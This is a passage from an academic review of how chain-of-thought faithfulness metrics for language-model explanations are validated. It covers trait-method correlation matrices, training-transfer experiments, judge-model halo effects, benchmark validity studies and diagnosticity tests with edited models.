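Faithfulness could be a construct of this second kind. An explanation might score higher for naming the main causes of an answer, stating nothing false, and containing steps that the answer relied on. The hint test would then measure part of the first component, and the filler-token test part of the third. A near-zero correlation between the two tests would not be evidence against the validity of either.

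This defense is legitimate, but researchers who adopt it can no longer present any single metric as a measure of faithfulness, only of one component. They also have to specify the components and their weights in advance, because otherwise they could explain away any disagreement between metrics by adding a new component. The index also needs a different kind of validation, because Borsboom and colleagues require the attribute to cause the scores, and a weighted total does not cause the scores it is calculated from.

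The defense does not cover every disagreement, because two measures of the same component should still agree. Young's classifiers all look for acknowledgment of a hint in the same chains, yet they gave conflicting labels in both directions for grader hints. The two deletion orders that Tomsett and colleagues compared also disagreed, though both test whether a map has found the pixels that matter. These results look like bad measurement, or at best like definitions too loose for anyone to tell whether the measurement is bad. The gap between the hint test and the filler-token test is more likely to reflect two real components, because a chain can influence an answer without naming everything that influenced the chain.

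### Training as a test of agreement

Correlations on a fixed set of chains can also miss a relationship between metrics because the chains vary too little. Sun and colleagues created more variation by training a model to do well on one metric. If two metrics measure the same property, this training should also improve the model's scores on the other.

Their framework, FaithMATE, samples 40 chains of thought for each question and scores them all with one metric. It then trains the model on the highest-scoring chain, either alone or paired with the lowest-scoring chain as an example of what to avoid. The transfer from metric $f_i$ to metric $f_j$ is

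$$\delta(f_i, f_j) = f_j(c') - f_j(c)$$

where $c$ is a chain from the original model and $c'$ is one from the model trained on $f_i$. Sun and colleagues used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets (OpenBookQA for science questions and LogiQA for logic puzzles) and six metrics. Four of the metrics edit the chain: early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and filler tokens. The fifth was CC-SHAP, which was too slow to train on, and the sixth was a graded version of the unlearning metric. Training raised the metric that it targeted in 55 of 60 runs, so the method works well enough to be informative.

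The scores on the other metrics rose more often than they fell:

| Trained on | Measured with | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| A text-editing metric | Another text-editing metric | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| A text-editing metric | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | Text-editing metrics and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| Adding mistakes | Paraphrasing | 4 of 12 (33%) |

The transfer between unlearning and the text-based metrics is the most encouraging result in this group of studies. Because unlearning changes the model's weights and the other metrics change the text, a shared way of editing can't easily explain the transfer. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler-token metric raised the unlearning score by 0.040, about 83% of the gain from training on unlearning directly. Training on the added-mistakes metric produced only about 21% of that direct gain.

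Sun and colleagues also conclude that the relationship is asymmetric, with unlearning the more reliable training target, but their counts don't support this well. They left out one set of results, from a Llama model trained on unlearning with LogiQA, because the text-based scores were so poor, yet they kept that model's results when the training target was a text-editing metric. Including the omitted results lowers the success rate for training on unlearning to 48 of 60 (80%), slightly below the 83% in the opposite direction.

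Transfer is also open to the same doubt as correlation. Suppose that training changes a model's faithfulness by $\Delta T$ and some contaminant by $\Delta M$. A second metric, with trait loading $a_2$ and method loading $b_2$, then changes by

$$\Delta X_2 = a_2\,\Delta T + b_2\,\Delta M$$

so its score can rise even if faithfulness has not changed at all. Accuracy is one thing that changed. It went up in every OpenBookQA run, by about 7 percentage points on average, and a model that has become better at the task may well respond differently to edits. On LogiQA the average accuracy hardly moved and most of the scores still rose, so this can't be the whole explanation. A control model, trained on pairs of chains chosen at random, would show how much of the gain comes from training as such.

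General sensitivity to edits is a more worrying contaminant because it raises adding-mistakes scores and lowers paraphrasing scores. If training mainly increased this sensitivity, gains on the first metric should come with losses on the second. Training on added mistakes raised the adding-mistakes score in 9 of 12 cases, and the paraphrasing score fell in 7 of those 9. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar reason for this pattern, which is that paraphrasing rewards stability while the other three text-editing metrics reward change.

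An experiment with merged models supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues trained copies of one Llama model on different text-editing metrics, then merged the copies in pairs by combining their weight changes. All six merged models did better than the original on early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens, but worse on paraphrasing. In the most successful one, the early-answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38. Greater faithfulness should have improved all four scores, or at least not worsened the paraphrasing score. The results fit better with the models having become easier to disturb.

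Two metrics can also both rise on average while responding to different chains. For one model, Sun and colleagues listed the 20 chains whose scores rose most on each metric. The unlearning list shared only one to three chains with each text-editing list, while the text-editing lists overlapped much more with each other. Training for one metric tended to raise the other on average, but a large gain on unlearning did little to predict whether the same chain had improved on a text-editing metric.

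## Studies that cross several traits with several methods

The FaithMATE experiments and Young's comparison of classifiers used several methods to measure a single trait. A few researchers have added a second trait, mostly outside faithfulness research.

### Faithfulness and readability of concepts

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct application of this design to explanations. Its explanations are concepts, which are patterns inside a language model that a person might recognize, such as one that responds to words about computer networks. Each layer of the model represents a word as a list of numbers, $h$, and a concept is a function $a(h)$ that is positive when the pattern is present. In the simplest case, $a(h) = v^T h$, where $v$ is a direction in the space of those numbers.

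Li and colleagues count a concept as faithful to the extent that changing it changes the model's output. They change it in two ways. The gradient method moves $h$ by a tiny amount in the direction that strengthens the concept most. Ablation makes the smallest change that brings the concept to zero:

$$h' = h - \frac{v^T h}{v^T v}\,v$$

The study measured the effect in four ways: the change in the model's prediction error, the divergence between its old and new predictions over the whole vocabulary, the change in its score for the word it had predicted, and the change in its score for the correct word. It used seven of the eight possible combinations of method and measure because the gradient method was too slow with the divergence.

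A concept is readable if people can easily see what it stands for. Li and colleagues estimated readability from how similar the words most closely tied to the concept are. Some of their measures are based on how often these words occur together in text, and others compare embeddings, the model's numerical representations of words. They treated the input words that activate a concept separately from the output words it makes more likely. In their judge-model measure, GPT-4 describes the concept from a few examples and then uses its description to guess where the concept is active.

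Before building the matrix, they screened all 14 measures for reliability. They computed each measure twice for 200 concepts, checked its consistency across ten batches of text, and required a reliability of at least 0.9. Four measures failed. The judge-model scores changed too much between runs, and one gradient measure and both co-occurrence measures varied too much between batches. That left six faithfulness measures and four readability measures.

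The screen did not reliably pick the more valid measures. Three people had rated the readability of the same 200 concepts, and these are the rank correlations with their ratings:

| Measure | Rated input readability | Rated output readability | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.67 | 0.12 | Failed |
| Embedding distance, input words | 0.26 | 0.16 | Passed |
| Embedding cosine, input words | 0.70 | 0.24 | Passed |
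| Embedding distance, output words | 0.21 | 0.76 | Passed |
| Embedding cosine, output words | 0.23 | 0.80 | Passed |

The judge model predicted people's ratings of input readability almost as well as the best measure did, but it failed the test for inclusion, so the matrix contains no judge-model scores. Embedding distance for input words passed, although it barely correlated with those ratings. Averaging several runs might have let the judge model pass, at a cost of about a dollar per concept per run.

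The table also gives good evidence for the cosine measures. They correlate at 0.70 and 0.80 with people's ratings of the same trait, and at only 0.24 and 0.23 with ratings of the other trait. The faithfulness measures have no equivalent check.

### What the concept matrix shows

The correlations in the matrix are Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The faithfulness measures correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, so two of them typically ordered a pair of concepts the same way about 75% of the time. Their correlations with readability were between 0.0 and 0.3. On average, the faithfulness measures therefore meet Campbell and Fiske's first two criteria. Most of the data came from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, but other layers and GPT-2 small gave similar results, usually within 0.1.

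Some of the agreement between faithfulness measures comes from shared methods. Measures agreed more when they used the same perturbation or the same way of measuring the output. Scores for the predicted word and the correct word were especially close, and they are identical whenever the model predicts correctly.

Even the two perturbations are mathematically related. Let $s$ be the slope of an output score along $v$, which is what the gradient method estimates. If the output responds roughly linearly, ablation changes that score by about

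$$-\frac{v^T h}{v^T v}\,s$$

Apart from its sign, this is the same slope multiplied by a factor that depends on how active the concept was. The two methods should therefore agree to some extent for any direction $v$, including a random one that corresponds to no concept. Researchers could compute the same correlations for random directions to find out how much of the 0.5 comes from this shared slope.

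The third criterion is that measures of the same trait should agree more than measures of different traits made by the same method. It cannot be tested for faithfulness here because all the faithfulness measures use perturbation and none of the readability measures do, so the cells for different traits measured by the same method are empty. In the invented matrix earlier, those cells showed that the text-corruption metric mostly measured general sensitivity to edits. Li and colleagues' faithfulness measures could have the same flaw, and this matrix would not show it.

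Readability is also an easy trait to compare against, because there is little reason to expect the similarity of a concept's words to predict how much the output changes when the concept changes. A low correlation between the two therefore rules out few rival explanations. A more demanding second trait would be the model's sensitivity to arbitrary changes of the same size, or how often the concept is active.

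How separate the traits appear also depends on whether the researcher compares individual concepts or averages for whole methods. Li and colleagues averaged their scores for three ways of finding concepts. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's activity into simpler parts, beat single neurons on every measure, and a supervised method called TCAV beat both. Faithfulness and readability were only weakly related across individual concepts, but the three methods ranked in the same order on both traits. Three methods are too few to estimate a correlation, and TCAV contributed only one concept. Still, someone who saw only these averages would have had no sign that the two traits differ.

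### Judge models and text quality

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, had earlier applied the same logic to metrics for generated text, and their matrices are fully crossed. They used 1,700 news summaries written by 17 models. Experts had rated each summary's coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Xiao and colleagues compared these ratings with scores for the same four qualities from G-Eval, a judge-model procedure, run once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. Averaging the correlations in their published matrix gives:

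| Pair of scores | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same quality, different methods | 0.62 |
| Different qualities, different methods | 0.59 |
| Different qualities, both from the experts | 0.52 |
| Different qualities, both from one judge model | 0.72 |

The judge models fail the third criterion. Two scores agree more closely when they come from the same judge than when both are meant to measure coherence. The comparison for the second criterion is nearly a tie, at 0.62 against 0.59, and a gap that small means little with only 17 summarization models. In one case, GPT-4's coherence score correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but at 0.75 with both their fluency ratings and their relevance ratings.

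The experts' ratings showed a milder version of the problem. In a second matrix, which treated each of three experts as a separate method, each expert's coherence and relevance ratings correlated with each other at 0.65 to 0.71. The correlations between different experts' coherence ratings were not much higher, at 0.69 to 0.81.

Some of the 0.72 must be real, because a model that writes fluent summaries probably also writes coherent ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, tries to remove this part and isolate the halo effect, which is the tendency of a rater's general impression to affect every score. It measures the effect as the correlation left between a rater's scores for different traits after a statistical model has accounted for the writers' ability. On one set of essays, the median for judge models was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters.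 On another it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. No judge model showed a larger halo effect than the more halo-prone human on either set.

### Fifty-six benchmarks

The largest study of this kind is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, in which Meera Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. A full matrix would need every concept, such as reasoning or bias, to be measured by every method, such as multiple choice or judge-model scoring, but benchmark designers don't coordinate in this way. Each chooses a task and scoring rule for one purpose, and many describe only loosely what they want to measure. There is also no validated benchmark to compare the others with.

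Desai and colleagues therefore adapted the criteria. They assigned each benchmark a concept based on its designers' description, ranked the 53 models on it, and correlated the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. They then checked whether benchmarks assigned the same concept agreed, and whether they agreed more than benchmarks assigned different concepts. They excluded four benchmarks that hardly separated the best models from the median, and four whose scores depended too much on whether models followed the answer format.

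Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, agreed fairly well with each other, but they agreed just as well with benchmarks for other capabilities. Summarization was the exception. Desai and colleagues found a similar result when they analyzed individual questions. They compared a statistical model that assumes one ability behind two benchmarks with one that assumes two, and measured how well each predicted which held-out questions a language model would answer correctly. Assuming two abilities raised AUROC by 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, two reasoning benchmarks differed slightly more than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. A single general ability could explain this, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove its influence.

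Among benchmarks assigned the same concept, the average correlation was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Several of the bias benchmarks measure both gender bias and racial bias, so together they resemble a small full matrix. Scores for the two biases on the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same bias on different benchmarks, by an average of 0.72, so these benchmarks fail the third criterion.

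The study also includes a test for relabeling a benchmark. The statistic is

$$R = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{other}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{own}}$$

where the two terms are the benchmark's average absolute correlations with benchmarks for another concept and with the rest of its own group. A positive value supports the other label. The accuracy score of BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, had a value of 0.15 for reasoning against bias (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might miss it through prejudice or through poor reasoning. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, kept its label, with values between −0.62 and −0.52 for three capabilities.

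Researchers could use the same test to check whether a faithfulness metric belongs with measures of plausibility, or of sensitivity to edits, rather than with other faithfulness metrics. But the result is relative, so a bias benchmark can get a positive value without measuring reasoning especially well, because bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another. Faithfulness metrics also agree poorly with one another, so a positive value could be due as much to weaknesses in the other metrics as to a fault in the one being tested.

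### When scores share a format

Desai and colleagues then took the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and estimated how much the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between benchmarks $i$ and $j$ depends on a shared concept and on a shared score format:

$$\rho_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{concept}}\,C_{ij} + \beta_{\text{format}}\,F_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$C_{ij}$ and $F_{ij}$ record whether the two benchmarks have the same concept and the same format. The researchers classified formats in two ways:

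| Formats distinguished | $\beta_{\text{format}}$ | $\beta_{\text{concept}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact match, free response with judge model | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Judge model, anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three formats, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. With two formats, judge-model scoring dominated, and sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement.

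The second row is weaker evidence than it appears, because judge scoring and concept almost coincide in these data. Judge models score nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. Any two judge-scored benchmarks are therefore both about refusal, and if they agree because they measure refusal, the regression can still attribute their agreement to the judges. Only the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, the one refusal benchmark not scored by a judge, separates the two explanations. It clustered with other multiple-choice tests and correlated at 0.50 with a law school admission test, which supports the format explanation. But it is only one benchmark, and choosing the safer of two options may be a different skill from refusing a dangerous request.

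The over-refusal benchmarks, which the regression left out, also use judge models. Refusal and over-refusal scores correlate at −0.42, but the correlation would be positive if judge scoring simply pushed all of a model's scores in the same direction. This doesn't rule out judge error, because a judge that mistakes some models' evasive replies for refusals would raise their refusal scores and lower their over-refusal scores.

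Desai and colleagues rescored four of the judge-scored benchmark datasets with a different judge model, and the gap between the two coefficients in the second row stayed at 0.58. The result is therefore probably not specific to their default judge, though both judges could share a bias.

Judge models also produce many faithfulness scores. If sharing a judge has a similar effect there, a judge's faithfulness scores could correlate more strongly with its clarity scores than with any perturbation metric, as Xiao and colleagues found for summary qualities. This is an inference from other tasks, since neither study included a faithfulness metric. The benchmark study also compared models, while validation studies often compare individual explanations. The risk may well be greater for faithfulness, because a refusal is visible in the reply being judged, while the computation behind an explanation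 is not visible in its text.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose checking how a judge responds to edits instead of relying on agreement. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the property in question unchanged, and reverse it when a minimal edit changes that property. They tested seven judge models and concluded that high agreement between judges is not evidence of validity. Simple predictors that used only the surface form of the text reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so a judge can match many labels without assessing the property they describe.

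### The missing matrix for chains of thought

Searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found no full matrix of traits and methods for chain-of-thought faithfulness metrics. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closest in *The Reliance Hypothesis*. They edited chains of thought in four ways (early answering, filler tokens, adding mistakes and paraphrasing) and measured the effect of each edit in three ways: the fall in the original answer's probability, the fall in its log probability, and whether the answer changed. For every edit, the three measures correlated at 0.67 or higher. But all three come from the same edited chain and the same model output, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

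The study has only one trait, how much an answer relies on the chain, but it partly controls for general sensitivity. Resck and colleagues predicted that models rely more on their reasoning when they cannot recall the answer, as with knowledge questions in languages that have little training text. Reasoning problems should show less of this effect, because a model has to work them out in any language. If models were simply easier to disturb in Yoruba than in English, both kinds of question should show it. The difference between the two kinds was in the predicted direction for 11 of the 12 combinations of edit and outcome, and statistically significant for seven. This is the kind of successful prediction that Cronbach and Meehl wanted, and it supports the claim that the edits measure reliance, though not that the chains are faithful.

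Resck and colleagues also reversed the usual scoring of the paraphrasing test, so that a changed answer counts as faithful. They treated paraphrasing as another kind of corruption because their paraphrases altered much of the text and changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as added mistakes did. Under the usual scoring, models answering knowledge questions in low-resource languages would be more faithful by one test and less faithful by the other. Researchers building a matrix need to decide how to score each test before they see the data.

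*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* reports correlations between a new metric and several existing ones, for one model on one set of logic puzzles. The new metric tests whether internal features shared by the reasoning chain and the answer cause the answer. It correlated at about 0.10 with metrics that edit text, 0.25 with unlearning and 0.30 with a metric based on tracing the model's circuits. The paper says these low values are expected because the metrics measure different dimensions of faithfulness. That may be right, but two bad metrics would also correlate weakly. The values are no higher than those Li and colleagues found between faithfulness and readability, which are supposed to be different traits. Because the study measured only one trait, it can't show whether the new metric correlates more with other faithfulness metrics than with, say, plausibility.

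Work on simulated personalities suggests that a full matrix is practical. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had language models play particular people. They measured six traits, such as assertiveness and intellectual curiosity, using the models' questionnaire answers, their choices between actions in short scenarios, and their free answers, which a judge model scored. In 63% to 75% of tests on three datasets, scores for the same trait from different methods agreed more than scores for different traits. A general tendency to score high on everything would not produce this difference.

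Zhang and colleagues warn that their matrix cannot separate agreement due to the persona from agreement due to the style of the model playing it, because one model gives all the answers. A matrix of perturbation metrics for a single model would have a similar weakness.

It can help to include a method from outside the model, such as human ratings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a trait-by-method matrix in which both methods are self-report questionnaires completed by the models. To test whether the self-reports predict behavior, the study relies mainly on human ratings of 300 responses, because judge models may share biases with the models they rate. People can judge how bold a reply is by reading it, but they can't tell whether an explanation is faithful that way, so outside evidence of faithfulness would have to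 come from experiments in which researchers already know how the model reached its answer.

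## Experiments in which the true reasoning is known

Two metrics may agree because both measure faithfulness or because they have something else in common. If researchers already know which explanations are faithful, they can test whether each metric distinguishes those from unfaithful ones. Psychologists call this known-groups evidence. For example, they can give a depression questionnaire to patients in treatment for depression and to people with no history of it. If both groups score the same, the questionnaire probably doesn't measure depression. If the patients score higher, it may, but the difference could also come from sleep, medication or age.

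Researchers who study faithfulness have to create the groups of faithful and unfaithful explanations themselves. They usually change the model or its prompt so that they know one reason for its answer, then check whether a metric gives a higher score to the explanation that states this reason. This is close to the causal test that Borsboom and colleagues ask for, because the experimenter varies faithfulness and checks whether the score changes with it. It is hard to create explanations that differ only in faithfulness.

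### Real attributions against random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began with a contradiction. For one sentence from a film review, sufficiency ranked LIME's attribution worst of four, while a metric that counts how many words must go before the classifier changes its answer ranked it best. To decide which metric to trust, they defined diagnosticity, the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

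$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful. A metric that assigns scores at random gets 0.5.

Chan and colleagues saw that this definition is circular in practice, since finding pairs with a known order already requires a way to measure faithfulness. They instead used pairs in which one explanation is very likely to be more faithful. The one presumed better came from one of six versions of established attribution methods, including LIME, and the other gave every word a random weight. They also proved that if the assumed order is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most $\varepsilon$. If 5% of the pairs are in the wrong order and the measured diagnosticity is 0.75, the true value could be anywhere from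 0.70 to 0.80. But researchers have to judge the value of $\varepsilon$ because they can't count the misordered pairs.

They tested six metrics on three text datasets and two kinds of classifier, with 8,000 pairs for each combination:

| Metric | BERT classifier | Convolutional classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Sufficiency | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Monotonicity (correlation as words are added) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
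| Correlation as words are removed | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Share of words deleted before the answer changes | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the answer | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The last row scores far worse than guessing because Chan and colleagues counted ties as failures, and most of the failures are ties. Deleting one word rarely changes a classifier's answer, so both explanations usually score 0 on this metric. The low score therefore shows that the metric seldom distinguishes two explanations, not that it ranks the wrong one higher.

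The top scores are also less impressive than they look, because random weights are easy to beat. On average, they give "a" and "that" as much weight as "amazingly". A dictionary of positive and negative words would probably beat them on comprehensiveness too, although it contains no information about the classifier. Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector did well on one saliency metric for a similar reason. In practice, researchers have to choose between two sensible attributions, and a metric that can tell a sensible attribution from noise may not help them choose.

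Overlap between an attribution method and the metric may also have raised some scores. One of the six attribution methods weights each word by how far the classifier's confidence falls when that word is deleted, which is comprehensiveness applied to a single word. As a better test, Chan and colleagues suggested that future work use a transparent model, such as a linear regression, whose weights are themselves the correct explanation.

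### Two models, one answer, different reasons

Random weights have no good equivalent for explanations in words. A metric could give a string of random words a low score just because it isn't fluent. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava therefore make both explanations fluent and change the model instead, a method they call Causal Diagnosticity.

An experimenter can edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. When asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both copies should answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, and the reverse is true of the London explanation. When applied to the Berlin copy, a good metric should score the Berlin explanation higher.

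Each pair earns the metric 1 point if it prefers the faithful explanation, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the unfaithful one. Diagnosticity is the average:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(\bar{\varepsilon},\, \tilde{\varepsilon}) \in Z} d(\bar{\varepsilon}, \tilde{\varepsilon})$$

where $Z$ is the set of pairs, $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the faithful explanation, $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ is the unfaithful one, and $d$ is the number of points.

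Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the filler-token test the Berlin copy answers "no" with probability 0.97 after the Berlin explanation, 0.91 after the London explanation, and 0.80 when dots replace either of them. The graded score is the fall in probability, which is 0.17 for Berlin and 0.11 for London, so the metric gets a point. The yes-or-no version records only whether the answer changed. It didn't in either case, so both explanations score 0 and the metric gets half a point.

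The example also shows that the filler-token test in this design picks whichever explanation leaves the model more confident. "Berlin" and "London" have the same number of letters, so both explanations turn into the same row of dots, and the 0.80 cancels out of the comparison. An explanation that matches the model's edited knowledge will probably leave it more confident, so the test can succeed for a good reason. However, an explanation can match what the model knows without describing how the model reached its answer.

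Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks in this way:

| Task | Example question | What the two copies are edited to treat as true |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher, or she is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? | Paris is the capital of France, or only a city in it |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apple and grape are fruit, or dog and grape are |
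| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has seven? | Baldwin has three, or he has four |

They mostly edited the models by adding the new fact to the prompt, and used MEMIT, which changes the weights, as a check. They wrote the explanations themselves because a model's own explanation may not mention the edited fact, but they concede that this makes the explanations less realistic. The six metrics were simulatability, CC-SHAP, and Lanham and colleagues' four ways of corrupting a chain of thought.

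### How the results changed between versions

The first version of the paper concluded that all the metrics it tested often failed to beat a random baseline. The version published in November 2025 is more positive, finding that the filler tokens metric is the most reliable overall, though the best metric still depends on the task and the model. It also finds that graded scores generally distinguish explanations better than yes-or-no scores, although they can be sensitive to noise and the choice of model.

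Part of the change comes from the scoring of ties, which earned nothing in the first version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper and half a point in a revision. With MEMIT edits to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, simulatability scored between 0.00 and 0.02 on three tasks in the first version and between 0.50 and 0.51 in the revision. The metric gave both explanations the same score almost every time, so the new rule correctly put it at chance, though the metric itself had not improved. The old rule also exaggerated the advantage of graded scores. In the first version, switching from yes-or-no to graded scoring raised the filler tokens score on fact-checking from 0.008 to 0.824, but ties may account for most of the 0.992 by which the yes-or-no score fell short of 1.

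In the same experiment, the paraphrasing metric's score on the analogy task fell from 0.68 to 0.19, so it went from usually picking the faithful explanation to usually picking the unfaithful one. The new rule for ties can't explain the fall, since it can only add points. The likely cause is a seemingly small change to the formula, in how it handles the direction of an effect. The published version counts a fall in the answer's probability differently from a rise, and Zaman and Srivastava note that this choice has a significant impact on the results.

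The revision also compares three sizes of Qwen model:

| Task | Filler tokens, 7B | 32B | 72B | Paraphrasing, 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Analogy | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Object counting | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

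The filler tokens metric averages 0.64 over these twelve cases, which is better than guessing, but it ranges from 0.22 to 0.94. On the analogy task, it goes from nearly always right to usually wrong as the model grows. Someone using the metric on a new task could not tell in advance how well it would work.

The two metrics' scores also tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of about −0.71 across the twelve cases. If both measured faithfulness, both should score above 0.5 and do well on the same cases. The way they are scored may explain why they don't. Filler tokens scores the fall in the answer's probability, while paraphrasing scores 1 minus the fall. An explanation that makes the model more confident therefore gains on the first metric and loses on the second, unless the paraphrase raises confidence equally. On object counting, paraphrasing scored the unfaithful explanation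 higher nearly 90% of the time in the two larger models. With the scale reversed, as in the study by Resck and colleagues, it would have been one of the best metrics on that task.

High diagnosticity doesn't guarantee a good AUROC. Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same answer to the same question, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally has no effect. AUROC compares explanations across questions, where those influences matter. Suppose that faithful explanations score 1 point higher on average, that random noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that average scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2. If everything is normally distributed, diagnosticity is 0.92 but AUROC is only 0.63. The metric would be good for choosing between two explanations of one answer, but poor for deciding which chains of thought to distrust across many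 questions.

### Edits that do not take hold

Causal Diagnosticity depends on the edits working. If the Berlin copy still relies on its original knowledge that Paris is the capital, neither explanation is faithful to it. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits using perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If an edit works, the explanation that matches it should have the lower perplexity. This was true of nearly all pairs on fact-checking, somewhat fewer on multi-hop reasoning and object counting, and fewer than half on the analogy task. They suggest this is because the analogy edits conflict with widely known facts.

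This makes the analogy scores hard to believe. If a share $e$ of the pairs are labeled correctly, a perfect metric can score at most $e$, because it disagrees with every incorrect label. Yet in the first version, CC-SHAP scored 0.94 on the analogy task with a Gemma model. Either perplexity is a poor check on the edits, or CC-SHAP was responding to something other than faithfulness.

The wording of the explanations is one possible cause. Every analogy pair contrasts a sentence about capitals with a sentence about cities, so any metric that consistently rates one wording higher will score far above or far below 0.5. This would also explain why filler tokens could score 0.93 with one model and 0.22 with another. This is less of a problem for fact-checking, because the occupations vary from pair to pair.

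A simple control would be to score each pair twice, once with each edited copy. A metric that measures faithfulness should score the Berlin explanation higher for one copy and the London explanation higher for the other. A metric that responds only to the text will score the same explanation higher both times, so it will be right once and average exactly 0.5. The same control would catch a metric that gives true statements higher scores. In object counting, only one copy's edits match reality, so if a test used only one copy, the faithful explanation could always be the true one as well. Zaman and Srivastava say that either copy can be used in most cases. The analogy task is an exception, because Paris is a city in France for both copies.

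Whether filler tokens ranks first also depends on how the researchers made the edits and explanations. With MEMIT, filler tokens still ranked first among the five chain-of-thought metrics, but it scored 0.77 on the analogy task and 0.50 on the other two. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote its own explanations, filler tokens scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks and fell to third, while paraphrasing came first, scoring 0.51 to 0.67.

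That second result doesn't necessarily count against filler tokens. Zaman and Srivastava found that the model's own explanations often left out the edited fact on the analogy and object-counting tasks. Two explanations that both omit it may be equally faithful, and then no metric could tell them apart. Researchers therefore have to choose between writing the explanations themselves, which gives them known labels but results that may not apply to real chains of thought, and using the model's own explanations, whose labels are doubtful.

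### Answers that reveal an intermediate step

Experimenters can also leave the model unmodified and choose tasks whose answers reveal part of the reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a 2026 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who designed tasks so that the output can show which intermediate computations must have occurred.

In a hypothetical task, a model gets a list of words and twenty numbered paragraphs, each ending in a different code word. It has to find the third word on the list, count its letters, go to the paragraph with that number and give the code word. If it answers "lantern", and only paragraph 7 ends in "lantern", it almost certainly arrived at the number 7, since a random guess would produce "lantern" only 5% of the time. If its chain of thought gives the count as six but the answer is still "lantern", the chain of thought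 misreports that step.

Such a task avoids several of the problems above. Researchers don't have to edit the model, the model writes its own chains, and the label comes from the answer rather than from a reader's impression of the text. Researchers can also label individual steps. If the chain has the correct word but the wrong count, only the second step is unfaithful.

But the label covers only what the answer reveals. "Lantern" shows that the model reached 7 but not how it got there. The model could have counted the letters or recalled the length of a familiar word, and a chain of thought that describes careful counting would pass the test in both cases. The task also has to be artificial enough that each answer corresponds to only one intermediate result. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't have this property, because many lines of reasoning lead to the same advice.

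The thesis raises the related objection that the "ground truth" in both this study and human labels is tied to particular tasks and constructions, so the results may not carry over to other settings. This is partly because each construction defines faithfulness differently. The faithful explanation is the one that states the edited fact in Causal Diagnosticity, the one that reports the right number in the code-word task, and the one that mentions the hint in a hint test. Each construction tests a different part of faithfulness, so a metric can do well on one and badly on another without any error in measurement. Success on one is evidence that a metric detects that part of faithfulness, but some metrics fail even at this.

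### Ordering two models by how openly they follow hints

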